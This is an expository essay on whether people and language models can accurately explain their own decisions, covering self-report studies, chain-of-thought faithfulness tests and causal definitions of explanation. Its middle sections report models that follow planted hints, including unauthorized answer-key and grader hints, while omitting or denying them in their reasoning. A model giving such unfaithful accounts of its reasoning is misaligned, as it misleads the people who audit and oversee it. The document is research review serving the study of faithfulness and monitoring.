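*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately people can describe a whole process of choosing, which none of the experiments described above did. It reports five studies with 1,144 participants. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between two options that differed in nine attributes. Two of these used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

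The researchers assumed that people give each attribute a weight, which is a number for how much it matters to them. In the standard model, the value of an option is

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

where each *x* is how the option scores on an attribute and each *w* is that attribute's weight, between −1 and 1. Someone who cares mainly about space might have a weight of 0.75 for size and 0.20 for the kitchen. The probability of choosing option A over option B is then

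*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*V*_A − *V*_B)))

where β is a number for how reliably the person picks the option with the higher value. A computer can work backwards from the 100 choices to the weights that best account for them.

However, people don't always weigh everything up, so Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts: choosing on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all, and considering only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. The possible combinations give six methods, including the standard model, which only 40% of participants used. Earlier studies had assumed that everybody used it, and so probably underestimated how well people understood their own choices.

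After making their choices, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute and which shortcuts they had used. The instructions had told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. For each person, the researchers then calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. Researchers have since applied the same measure to language models.

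| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Average correlation for paid observers | about 0.63 | no observers | about 0.32 |

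People identified their method correctly well above the chance rate of about one time in six, but more than half still got some part of it wrong. They knew much more about which factors mattered to them than about how they had combined those factors.

About half the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which makes a high score easier to get. If a person's fitted weights are 1 for size and 0 for everything else, reporting size alone gives a perfect correlation, while reporting any other attribute alone gives −0.125. But excluding these people lowers the averages only slightly, as the table shows. The averages remain fairly high even when calculated from only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, at 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films.

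A correlation is also unaffected by scale, so someone who reported every weight as half its true size would still score 1. Morris and colleagues therefore measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights. The gap was 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films, on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Beating the observer

In the remaining two studies, 421 observers each watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant, clicked on the option the person had picked each time, and then reported the person's weights and method. Unlike the original participants, the observers earned a bonus for accuracy. They also had far more information than the outsiders in the job study, who had only a summary of the factors. They still did worse than the original participants, whose correlations were on average 27% higher for homes and 78% higher for films. The original participants were also better at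 naming the whole method, but that difference was smaller and statistically less certain.

These results contradict Nisbett and Wilson's prediction that observers would generally do as well as the people making the decisions, but they don't prove that people watched themselves decide. Someone who has always hated small homes could report a high weight for size without remembering any of the 100 choices. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested checking for this by asking people for their weights before they begin, but Morris and colleagues only asked afterwards. They argue that self-knowledge of this kind is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers who resembled their partner demographically also did no better than the others. The researchers accept that other explanations remain possible.

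Morris and colleagues also described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the experts predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights, roughly half the true figure. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average of 0.32. But the experts' average prediction for how many people would name their whole method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

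### Causes that were not on the list

People were much more accurate about homes than about stockings partly because Morris and colleagues asked only about the nine attributes they had shown participants in a table, and position was not one of them. The researchers shuffled the order of the options and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. The exclusion was a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it also removed the people whom position had influenced most. The high correlations therefore show that people can rank the causes they were considering, but not that they would notice one they had never thought of.

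*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-reading of the stockings study, makes a similar distinction. It argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process, and that introspection is only supposed to reveal the process. On this view, a shopper who reports comparing the knit of the stockings may be describing the comparison correctly, even though the stockings' position determined its result.

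This defends introspection fairly well, but it is a weaker defence of the shopper's explanation, which still leaves out position. A loan officer might carefully compare two applicants' incomes but give one the benefit of the doubt because of an accent. The officer's account of the comparison would be true, but it would omit the cause that the other applicant would most want to know about. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be motivated not to notice or admit to their social biases.

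Real choices also rarely come in tables, and people may find it harder to report the influence of attributes that nobody has listed for them. Weak evidence from a student thesis suggests that accuracy may vary with the subject too. In *What You Bring to the Table*, Farber (2026) asked 471 people to make 27 choices between foods that differed in nine attributes. Only 12.9% of them named the same most important attribute as the one inferred from their choices, when guessing would give about 11%. But Farber couldn't identify a systematic strategy for more than half the participants, so the attributes inferred for them may have been wrong. Farber also used fewer choices than Morris and colleagues, who used 100 because their simulations showed that they needed a large number to measure one person's weights accurately.

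Even with 100 choices, individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Some of this spread is probably noise, because each person's correlation is calculated from only nine pairs of numbers. The researchers looked for traits that predicted accuracy, including reasoning ability and how insightful people considered themselves, and found none. So a person's confidence in their self-knowledge is not a good substitute for testing it.

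People can explain their own decisions to varying degrees, and a bank could measure how well its loan officers do this. It would need invented applications, because income and postcode tend to be correlated in real ones, which makes their effects hard to separate. Each officer would decide a hundred applications and then report which factors had influenced those decisions. A colleague who had seen the same decisions would also report which factors had influenced them. If the bank also varied details that officers are not supposed to consider, such as an applicant's name, it could test whether an officer who accurately describes the role of income is equally accurate about the other factors.

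## When the reasons given are not the causes

The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study gave reasons that could justify buying a pair of stockings but could not explain why they had picked that pair. Language models can also give reasons that could justify an answer but do not explain why they produced it. But researchers can sometimes look inside a model and compare its stated reason with the computation that produced the answer.

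### How a model added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers asked for 36 + 59 in one word, and the model answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach.

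The researchers traced the model's calculation using a stand-in network, like those that Ladner and Althoff tested, with features that represent things such as a number ending in 6. They found that two parallel paths had led to the answer. One made a rough estimate, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together they gave 95. None of the steps the researchers identified carried a 1.

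The model's account fully justifies the answer, because anyone can follow the steps and confirm that it is 95. The account is mostly wrong as an explanation of how the model reached that answer, although one path does combine the 6 and the 9. Someone who believed it might expect the model to make a schoolchild's mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and would look for faults in the wrong place.

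Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but it separately learned to do sums as training adjusted its weights. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain their own behavior using shared theories.

The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of the mechanism, so the model could have a carrying step they didn't see. But they also had causal evidence for the last-digit path. The same "6 + 9" feature was active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, and when they replaced it with a "9 + 9" feature, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* examined three other models and also found a method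 unlike the schoolbook one, in which the models represent numbers as points on a helix and seem to add by manipulating it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum after answering. Models can also write out their reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought, and developers train reasoning models to do this at length. Reasoning written before the answer is not always its cause, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes cases where it was and cases where it wasn't. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step it had written down. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts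 one such case, in which the hint gave the answer as 4 and the model wrote down 0.8 as an intermediate value because 0.8 would lead to 4.

### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that readers can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Readers' ratings measure plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg's main worry is that a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

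Making a model's explanations look more human can make them match the model less well. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models label texts, for example as positive or negative film reviews. Each model then had to edit the text as little as possible so that its own label would change, and the edit counted as faithful if the label did change. When the researchers told models to identify the key evidence first, the edits fell more often on words that people had marked as evidence, but they changed the label less often.

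Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rested on three assumptions, which they did not necessarily endorse. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, one can test an explanation by checking whether it leads to the same decisions as the model. But a program that carries the 1 would also have answered 95, so the assumption fails even for addition.

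Under the second assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method would then fail if it gave different reasons for refusing two nearly identical loan applications. The third assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It supports tests that delete the words ranked most important in an explanation and check whether the decision changes. The assumption is false when factors interact, for example if a debt counts against an applicant only when their income is low.

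Researchers mostly used these tests to show that a method was not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive, because an explanation is an approximation and must differ from the model somewhere, so someone will always find a counterexample. If every method fails, the results don't help anyone choose between them. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A bank might find that its explanations are reliable for salaried applicants but not for self-employed ones. They left other researchers to work out how to measure this.

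### Planting a hint

One widely used test produces a grade without any access to a model's internals. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Check whether the model has switched to the hinted answer. If it has, count the hint as a cause.
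4. Read the model's reasoning to see whether it acknowledges the hint.

The grade is the share of hint-driven answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint:

faithfulness rate = (switched answers that acknowledge the hint) / (all switched answers)

This rate excludes the cases in which the hint changed nothing, so a model that mentioned every hint it saw would get a perfect score. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four outcomes instead. In its example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model must say whether Jordan did so to be helpful or to take credit. The researchers then insert the word "secretly".

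| | Explanation mentions "secretly" | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Faithful | Leaves out a cause |
| Answer stays the same | Names something that was not a cause | Faithful |

Over many such pairs, one can calculate the correlation between whether the inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that always mentions the word then scores zero, as does one that never does. (Cheah and colleagues also trained models to do better on this measure.)

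### What the hints revealed

Barez and colleagues describe an early version of this test, from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers but, like the people who chose the right-most stockings, never mentioned the position.

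In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. According to Young, the unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so a long, careful-looking argument is not necessarily faithful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also mentions cases in which models used a hint but wrote that they saw no hints in the question.

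Young's figures, from March 2026, are higher. They cover 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Excluding one hint that only reordered the options, the hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

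The figures also depend on how the reasoning is judged. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and passed only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint said | Switched answers | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, second procedure |
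|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

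The gap is largest for the professor, probably because a word search counts any mention of the professor as an acknowledgement, even if the reasoning then presents another argument as decisive. Both procedures show that models often leave out a cause, but a difference of 10 points between two studies may come more from the marking than from the models.

This makes it hard to tell whether models have improved. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the 2025 figure for a model of the same name. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the developer may have updated the model.

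It also matters which text people read. Reasoning models produce a reasoning trace and then a separate answer, and many users read only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) sorted 10,506 cases in which models had followed a misleading hint, and found no acknowledgement of the hint in either text in 11.8% of them. Using a rougher word count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Most of the acknowledgements missing from the answers were therefore in the traces, where people who read only the answer would not see them.

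### Judging explanations by their use

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a July 2026 position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves. It argues that each of Jacovi and Goldberg's three assumptions fails for language models. The same model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input. Removing a comma can change an answer, so it is unclear which inputs count as similar. Deleting words may have no effect, because a model can fall back on what it learned in training. For example, some models still label a review as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling.

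The first objection is a good reason not to rely on a single run. If a model switches to the hinted answer by chance, the hint didn't influence it, and the test wrongly marks its reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint. One remedy is to run the model many times with and without the hint and compare how often it gives each answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) takes a similar approach, resampling the model at different points in its reasoning to find where a hint takes effect.

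Young ran each question only once per condition, with settings meant to reduce randomness, so the number of switches due to chance can only be estimated roughly. The hint that only reordered the options put the wrong answer first, and models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs, about 3%. If chance switches are no more common than that, they could account for at most 186 of the 650 switches after the hint about an earlier conversation. Removing all 186 from the unacknowledged cases would raise the acknowledgment rate for that hint from 35.5% to about 50%. Randomness could therefore explain part of the low rate, but probably not most of it.

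The other two objections are weaker against tests that use planted hints. To control for sensitivity to wording, researchers can add an irrelevant sentence of the same length and measure how often that changes the answer. The test also only adds the hint and leaves the rest of the input unchanged, so it doesn't need the parts of the input to act independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that when deletion has no effect, this can be evidence against the explanation. If a model's explanation cites the word "dreadful" as the reason for its verdict, but the verdict is the same without it, the word was probably not decisive.

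Herrewijnen and colleagues would also judge explanations by whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. A trial could compare doctors who see a model's explanations with doctors who don't, and measure their accuracy, their workload and how often they wrongly overrule the model. But Herrewijnen and colleagues call usefulness a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute", and hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is hard to reconcile with their criticism of the tests, because people who can't measure faithfulness can't tell which explanations are safe to act on. Their solution is to treat a model's explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate, such as a list of the clinical evidence for and against a diagnosis.

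Usefulness alone would be a poor measure of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. These highlights would help users tell correct answers from wrong ones, but would not show how the model decides.

Barez and colleagues argue that a useful but false reason can also hide a fault. In one of their examples, a model reaches a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar patients in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation helps the doctor check this diagnosis, but if the copying goes wrong for some type of patient, the textbook explanation won't reveal the error. In another example, a self-driving car detects a cyclist, classifies the cyclist as a static sign and reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the report would try to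 repair the car's object detection, which was working.

This mistake may be common in research. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and found that 21.7% relied on a model's written reasoning as an account of what that model had computed. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

Barez and colleagues give three reasons to expect more of machines' explanations than of people's, even if people's are often unfaithful too. Others can check people's accounts against documents and licences, training can teach a model to conceal what drives it, and researchers may inspect a model in ways that would be wrong with a person. The last reason seems the strongest. An auditor can run one loan application through a model a thousand times with a single detail changed, which is impossible with a loan officer, who would remember the first one.

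They don't want to abandon written reasoning, however. On hard problems, a model may need the written steps to reach the answer, in which case the steps are among the answer's causes. Incomplete reasoning can also help someone monitor a model for misconduct, as long as it sometimes reveals a bad intention.

### Checking a proof and checking for bias

A justification is enough when the reader only needs to know whether the result is right and can check everything relevant to that. A mathematical proof is the clearest case. If every step is valid, the theorem is true, even if the model remembered the proof, guessed it or worked backwards from a hint. Checking the steps can also expose some bad reasoning without any study of the model. Barez and colleagues describe a solution that gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, later uses the correct value of 13 without comment, and arrives at the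 right perimeter. Anyone checking the steps would reject the argument.

Even a valid proof of a model's answer is little help in predicting how the model will do on the next problem. The carrying method shows that 36 + 59 is 95, but that is no reason to trust the model with ten-digit numbers, because the model may not use that method.

Justification is not enough when someone is checking for bias, because more than one decision may be defensible. Suppose a bank's model refuses one applicant on £30,000 and approves another with the same income and similar debts. Telling the first applicant that £30,000 is too little can't explain why the model approved the second. If their postcodes made the difference, an auditor could find a good reason in every refusal letter and still miss the bias. To find it, the auditor would have to change only the postcode on an application, then check whether the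 decision changes and whether the letter mentions the postcode.

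## Grading a partial explanation of one decision

If changing only the postcode on a loan application changes the decision, "because of your postcode" is true, but it may still be a poor explanation. The postcode might have been enough for a refusal by itself, or it might have mattered only because income and debt had already brought the application close to refusal. Grading such an answer requires a definition of a complete explanation to compare it with. *Causes and Explanations*, by the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, gives a definition that requires far less than a list of everything the decision depended on.

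### What counts as an explanation

Halpern and Pearl treat an explanation as a fact that the asker doesn't yet know and that, if true, would be a cause of the outcome. What counts as an explanation therefore depends on what the asker already knows. In an example they take from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of making asbestos products. Someone who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer needs to hear about his job, while someone who already knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer.

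The definition uses a causal model *M*, which consists of variables and equations that say how they depend on each other. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and a full setting of these is a context, *u*. Given a context, the equations fix everything else. *K* is the set of contexts that the asker considers possible. A fact *X* = *x*, which may involve several variables, explains an outcome φ relative to *K* if it meets four conditions:

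1. The outcome occurs in every context the asker considers possible: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ φ for every *u* in *K*. (The sign ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in that model and context.)
2. Wherever the fact holds, it is a cause of the outcome: *X* = *x* is a sufficient cause of φ in (*M*, *u*) for every *u* in *K* where (*M*, *u*) ⊨ *X* = *x*.
3. The fact contains nothing superfluous: no smaller part of *X* = *x* satisfies condition 2.
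4. The asker doesn't already know whether the fact holds: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ ¬(*X* = *x*) for some *u* in *K*, and (*M*, *u*′) ⊨ *X* = *x* for some *u*′ in *K*.

The simplest way to test whether a fact caused an outcome is the but-for test, in which we change the fact, leave everything else alone and check whether the outcome changes. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome. Suppose two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match would have burned it down. The forest would still have burned without the first match, so the first match fails the test. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow some other variables to change too, within limits. If the second arsonist had dropped no match, the first match would have made the difference, so it counts as a cause. A "sufficient cause" in condition 2 may include irrelevant facts, such as the arsonist sneezing,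 which condition 3 removes.

In another example from Gärdenfors, Victoria has a tan. She may have been to the Canary Islands, where it may have been sunny, and she may have used a tanning salon. "She went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny" meets all four conditions, but "She went to the Canary Islands" fails the second, because it might have been cloudy there and she might have got her tan at the salon. Most people would accept the shorter answer anyway, and Halpern and Pearl call it a partial explanation.

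### The goodness of a partial explanation

To grade a partial explanation, Halpern and Pearl remove from *K* the contexts in which the fact holds but doesn't cause the outcome. They call what remains *K*(*X* = *x*, φ), and define

goodness = Pr(*K*(*X* = *x*, φ) | *X* = *x*)

The goodness of a partial explanation is the probability that the stated fact explains the outcome, given that the fact is true. A complete explanation has a goodness of 1. If the chance of sun in the Canary Islands was 0.9, "she went to the Canary Islands" has a goodness of 0.9.

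That 0.9 has to be the probability of sun for someone who already knows that Victoria is tanned and that she went, because the tan is itself evidence of sun. If weather records alone gave a 0.9 chance of sun, and Victoria had an independent 0.2 chance of using a salon, the goodness would be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 0.98.

Borner (2023), in *Causal Explanations*, gives a probability to every context that fits the tan:

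| Went to the Canaries | Sunny there | Used a salon | Probability | Does the trip explain the tan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.3 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.3 | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.1 | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.2 | She didn't go |
| No | No | Yes | 0.1 | She didn't go |

Victoria took the trip in the first three rows, which have a total probability of 0.7. The trip explains her tan in the first two, which have a total probability of 0.6. The goodness is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86.

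Borner argues that Halpern and Pearl's measure can overstate how complete an explanation is. The trip alone is a complete explanation only for someone who already believes it was sunny, so Borner adds up the probabilities of all the sunny contexts, whether or not Victoria went, and gets 0.8. The gap is larger in a second example, where Victoria goes only when it is sunny, so the goodness is 1 while Borner's measure gives 0.6. Borner's figure rises to 0.75 if we drop the one context in which she gets no tan, since there is then nothing to explain. Halpern and Pearl's measure seems better for grading a reason that somebody has given, because once Victoria says that she went, the contexts in which she stayed at home no longer matter.

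### Outcomes with no complete explanation

The model might have a variable for the trip but treat the weather and the salon as outside factors, which an explanation may not cite. The trip is then still a partial explanation, but nothing in the model can complete it. Halpern and Pearl accept that this makes the tan inexplicable, and note that people do call some events inexplicable.

Adding a variable for the weather makes a complete explanation possible again, although nothing about Victoria or the islands has changed. Halpern and Pearl observe that people often create explanations by naming a hidden factor. Their examples are gods and the names doctors give to clusters of symptoms.

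This makes completeness rather easy to achieve. A bank's model might refuse some applicants for reasons nobody has traced. The bank could call whatever is responsible an "elevated risk profile" and add it as a variable. "You had an elevated risk profile" might then meet all four conditions, but the applicant would learn almost nothing from it. A name is more useful if people can detect the factor without looking at the outcome, as they can with the weather.

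### Goodness and explanatory power

A forest fire needs oxygen. If the asker knows there was oxygen, condition 4 rules out "there was oxygen" as an explanation. But if the asker thinks there is a very small chance that there was no oxygen and some other gas fed the fire, it becomes a very good partial explanation, though hardly anyone would be satisfied with it.

What it lacks is explanatory power. Halpern and Pearl measure this with the same set of contexts, but use Pr⁻, the asker's probabilities from before they learned of the outcome:

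explanatory power = Pr⁻(*K*(*X* = *x*, φ) | *X* = *x*)

Halpern and Pearl measure a fact's explanatory power by how likely the fact was to bring about the outcome. Learning that the air contains oxygen hardly changes the chance of a forest fire, while learning that an arsonist has dropped a match raises it a lot. Gärdenfors had based explanatory power on the probability of the outcome given the fact, without requiring the fact to be a cause, so a falling barometer would explain rain very well. On Halpern and Pearl's measure, it has no explanatory power because it never causes rain.

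A reason for refusing a loan can have the same fault as the oxygen explanation. Suppose a bank lends to nearly every millionaire and to most other people, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the file asks why the bank refused someone. The answer "the applicant was not a millionaire" has a goodness close to 1, because having a million pounds would nearly always have changed the decision. But it has little power, because most people without a million pounds get their loans.

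Explanations with more power tend to be more specific, and so less likely to be true. Halpern and Pearl see no obvious way to weigh power against probability. The terms also vary between papers. *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (Eiter and Lukasiewicz, 2002) uses "explanatory power" as another name for goodness.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, adapted these ideas to machine learning. The trained model serves as the causal model, so nobody has to guess the equations, and the contexts are the different inputs it might receive. For a feature *x*ⱼ with the value *a* and an output *y*\*, they define two scores:

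necessity: α = Pr(*x*ⱼ = *a* is a cause of *y*\* | *x*ⱼ = *a*, *y* = *y*\*)

sufficiency: β = Pr(*y* = *y*\* | *x*ⱼ ← *a*)

Among cases that have both the feature value and the output, necessity is the share in which the value caused the output. Under the plain but-for test, this is how often changing that feature alone would change the output. Sufficiency is how often the output occurs when someone sets the feature to *a*, whatever it was before, and everything else varies. The arrow in the second formula stands for setting the feature. Halpern and Pearl's goodness corresponds to necessity. Chockler and Halpern (2024) point out in *Explaining Image Classifiers* that Halpern and Pearl's definition has no counterpart to sufficiency, despite the phrase "sufficient cause".

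A simple loan rule shows why two scores are useful. Suppose 40% of applicants at every level of debt have a low income, and the explanation for a refusal is "high debt".

| The bank refuses if | Necessity of high debt | Sufficiency of high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Debt is high **and** income is low | 1 | 0.4 |
| Debt is high **or** income is low | 0.6 | 1 |

Under the first rule, every refused applicant has both high debt and a low income, and would get the loan with lower debt alone, so necessity is 1. If every applicant had high debt, the bank would refuse only the 40% with low incomes, so sufficiency is 0.4. Under the second rule, high debt always leads to refusal, so sufficiency is 1. But lower debt would help only the 60% of applicants whose incomes aren't low, so necessity is 0.6.

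A single number, such as the amount by which high debt raises the chance of refusal, would hide this difference. That increase is 0.4 under the first rule (from 0 to 0.4) and 0.6 under the second (from 0.4 to 1), but a reader can't tell from either figure whether high debt was necessary or sufficient for the refusal. Under the first rule, "high debt and low income" scores 1 on both measures, so it is a complete explanation.

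Which score matters depends on the purpose. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) links sufficiency to reproducing a failure and necessity to avoiding it. An engineer can generate more failed tests by keeping the sufficient elements of a scene and varying the rest. A refused applicant usually cares more about necessity, because it indicates whether paying off the debt would help.

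With many features, nobody can check every case, so Mothilal and colleagues check a sample. To estimate whether a feature is necessary, they vary only that feature and search for inputs that change the output. To estimate whether it is sufficient, they hold it fixed and vary the others. They used this to test LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that give each feature an importance score, on three datasets about income and credit. The top-ranked features were often neither necessary nor sufficient. In two of the datasets, they found more ways to change the decision without changing the top three features than by changing any one of them.

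Explanation methods can differ on the most important reason for a decision. For a model that predicts hospital admissions from more than 200 features, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint first, SHAP ranked demographic features first, and a counterfactual method called DiCE ranked triage features first.

### When the but-for test fails

The 0.6 in the table depends on the plain but-for test. Chockler and Halpern use Halpern's later definition, under which a fact passes the necessity test if it is part of a cause. Under the either-or rule, an applicant with high debt and low income would not get the loan if only one of those facts changed, but would if both did. The two facts together are therefore a cause of the refusal. Since high debt is part of that cause, its necessity rises from 0.6 to 1. Chockler and Halpern give the example of three voters, any one of whom can elect a candidate.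 They argue that voter A's vote should explain the victory even when voter C voted the same way.

Both figures are right, but they measure different things. The 0.6 is the chance that paying off the debt would be enough to change a refusal. The 1 means that debt contributed to every refusal of someone with high debt, which an auditor may want to know. A necessity score is hard to interpret unless whoever reports it names the test.

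The but-for test sometimes misses the cause altogether. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary Old Boys' Club Bank that checks men's credit and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she were a man, she would fail the credit check, and if she had good credit, the bank would still reject her without checking it. Neither change alone would get her the loan, so by the but-for test neither her gender nor her credit caused the rejection.

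Halpern's definition allows facts about what actually happened to stay fixed during the test. Alice never had a credit check, so she never failed one. Her gender was the cause of the refusal because, with the fact that she failed no check held fixed, she would have got the loan as a man, while better credit would still have made no difference.

Finding the right facts to hold fixed is difficult. Eiter and Lukasiewicz report that deciding what counts as an explanation is intractable in general but feasible for some special types of model. Urbaniak and colleagues average over randomly sampled choices of facts instead of searching for one that works. In their tests, with a one-hour limit, the exact search timed out at 17 variables, while the sampling method kept working up to somewhere between 73 and 145. With 89 variables, it still identified causes correctly 85% of the time. However, the analyst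 has to choose how likely each set of fixed facts and each alternative value is to be sampled, and these choices affect the score. Sampling can also miss a dependence that appears only under a rare combination of facts and values.

### Scores that depend on the cases and variables

If only 10% of applicants had low incomes and the bank kept the same rules, the sufficiency of high debt under the first rule would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and its necessity under the second would rise from 0.6 to 0.9.

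Rare outcomes make this worse. Chockler and Halpern describe a brain-scan classifier that nearly always answers "no tumour", because few people have one. A single pixel can then score highly on both measures as an explanation of that answer. They suggest calculating the probabilities over patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring scores very close to 1. An explanation would then have to cover all the likely tumour sites. Subtracting the rate at which the answer occurs anyway should also help, since one pixel hardly changes that rate.

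For images, whether a set of pixels is sufficient also depends on what is done to the rest of the picture. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a small set of pixels that was enough for a classifier to label a photograph "ladybug" when everything else was masked. When they revealed a few more pixels, the label changed to a young newt, so the first set was sufficient only with the other pixels masked. In another photograph, of a washbasin, a tiny set of pixels produced the right label with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image. An explanation that was sufficient and necessary and matched the original confidence had to include 82% of the image.

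It is partly legitimate for the score to depend on probabilities, because high debt is more often decisive at a bank whose other applicants are well paid. But the score is misleading if the bank reports it without saying which applicants it covers.

The choice of variables is a more serious problem. Mothilal and colleagues assume that each feature can change while the others stay the same, but a pay rise may also reduce someone's debt. A score calculated by changing only one of them may be based on applicants who hardly exist. It also matters whether the model groups possible causes into one variable. Halpern and Pearl don't allow explanations of the form "A or B", so "there was an arsonist" can explain a fire only if the model has a variable for whether there was at least one arsonist.

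Omissions are easier to spot in an explanation of a trained model's decision than in an explanation of a person's, because the model's inputs form a definite list. An auditor can notice that an explanation does not cover the postcode, whereas nobody can list everything a loan officer might react to. The list helps less when the inputs are pixels or words, because someone has to group them into factors that people can understand.

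### What the asker already knows

A refused applicant usually knows their own income, so under Condition 4 "your income was £30,000" can't explain the refusal to them, although it may be exactly what they need to hear. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) gives a similar example. Bob knows that a house had a thatched roof and that there had been a drought, but not which of these can start a fire. If only the roof mattered, the best answer is "because it had a thatched roof". Bob already knew about the roof, but he learns from the answer how fires start.

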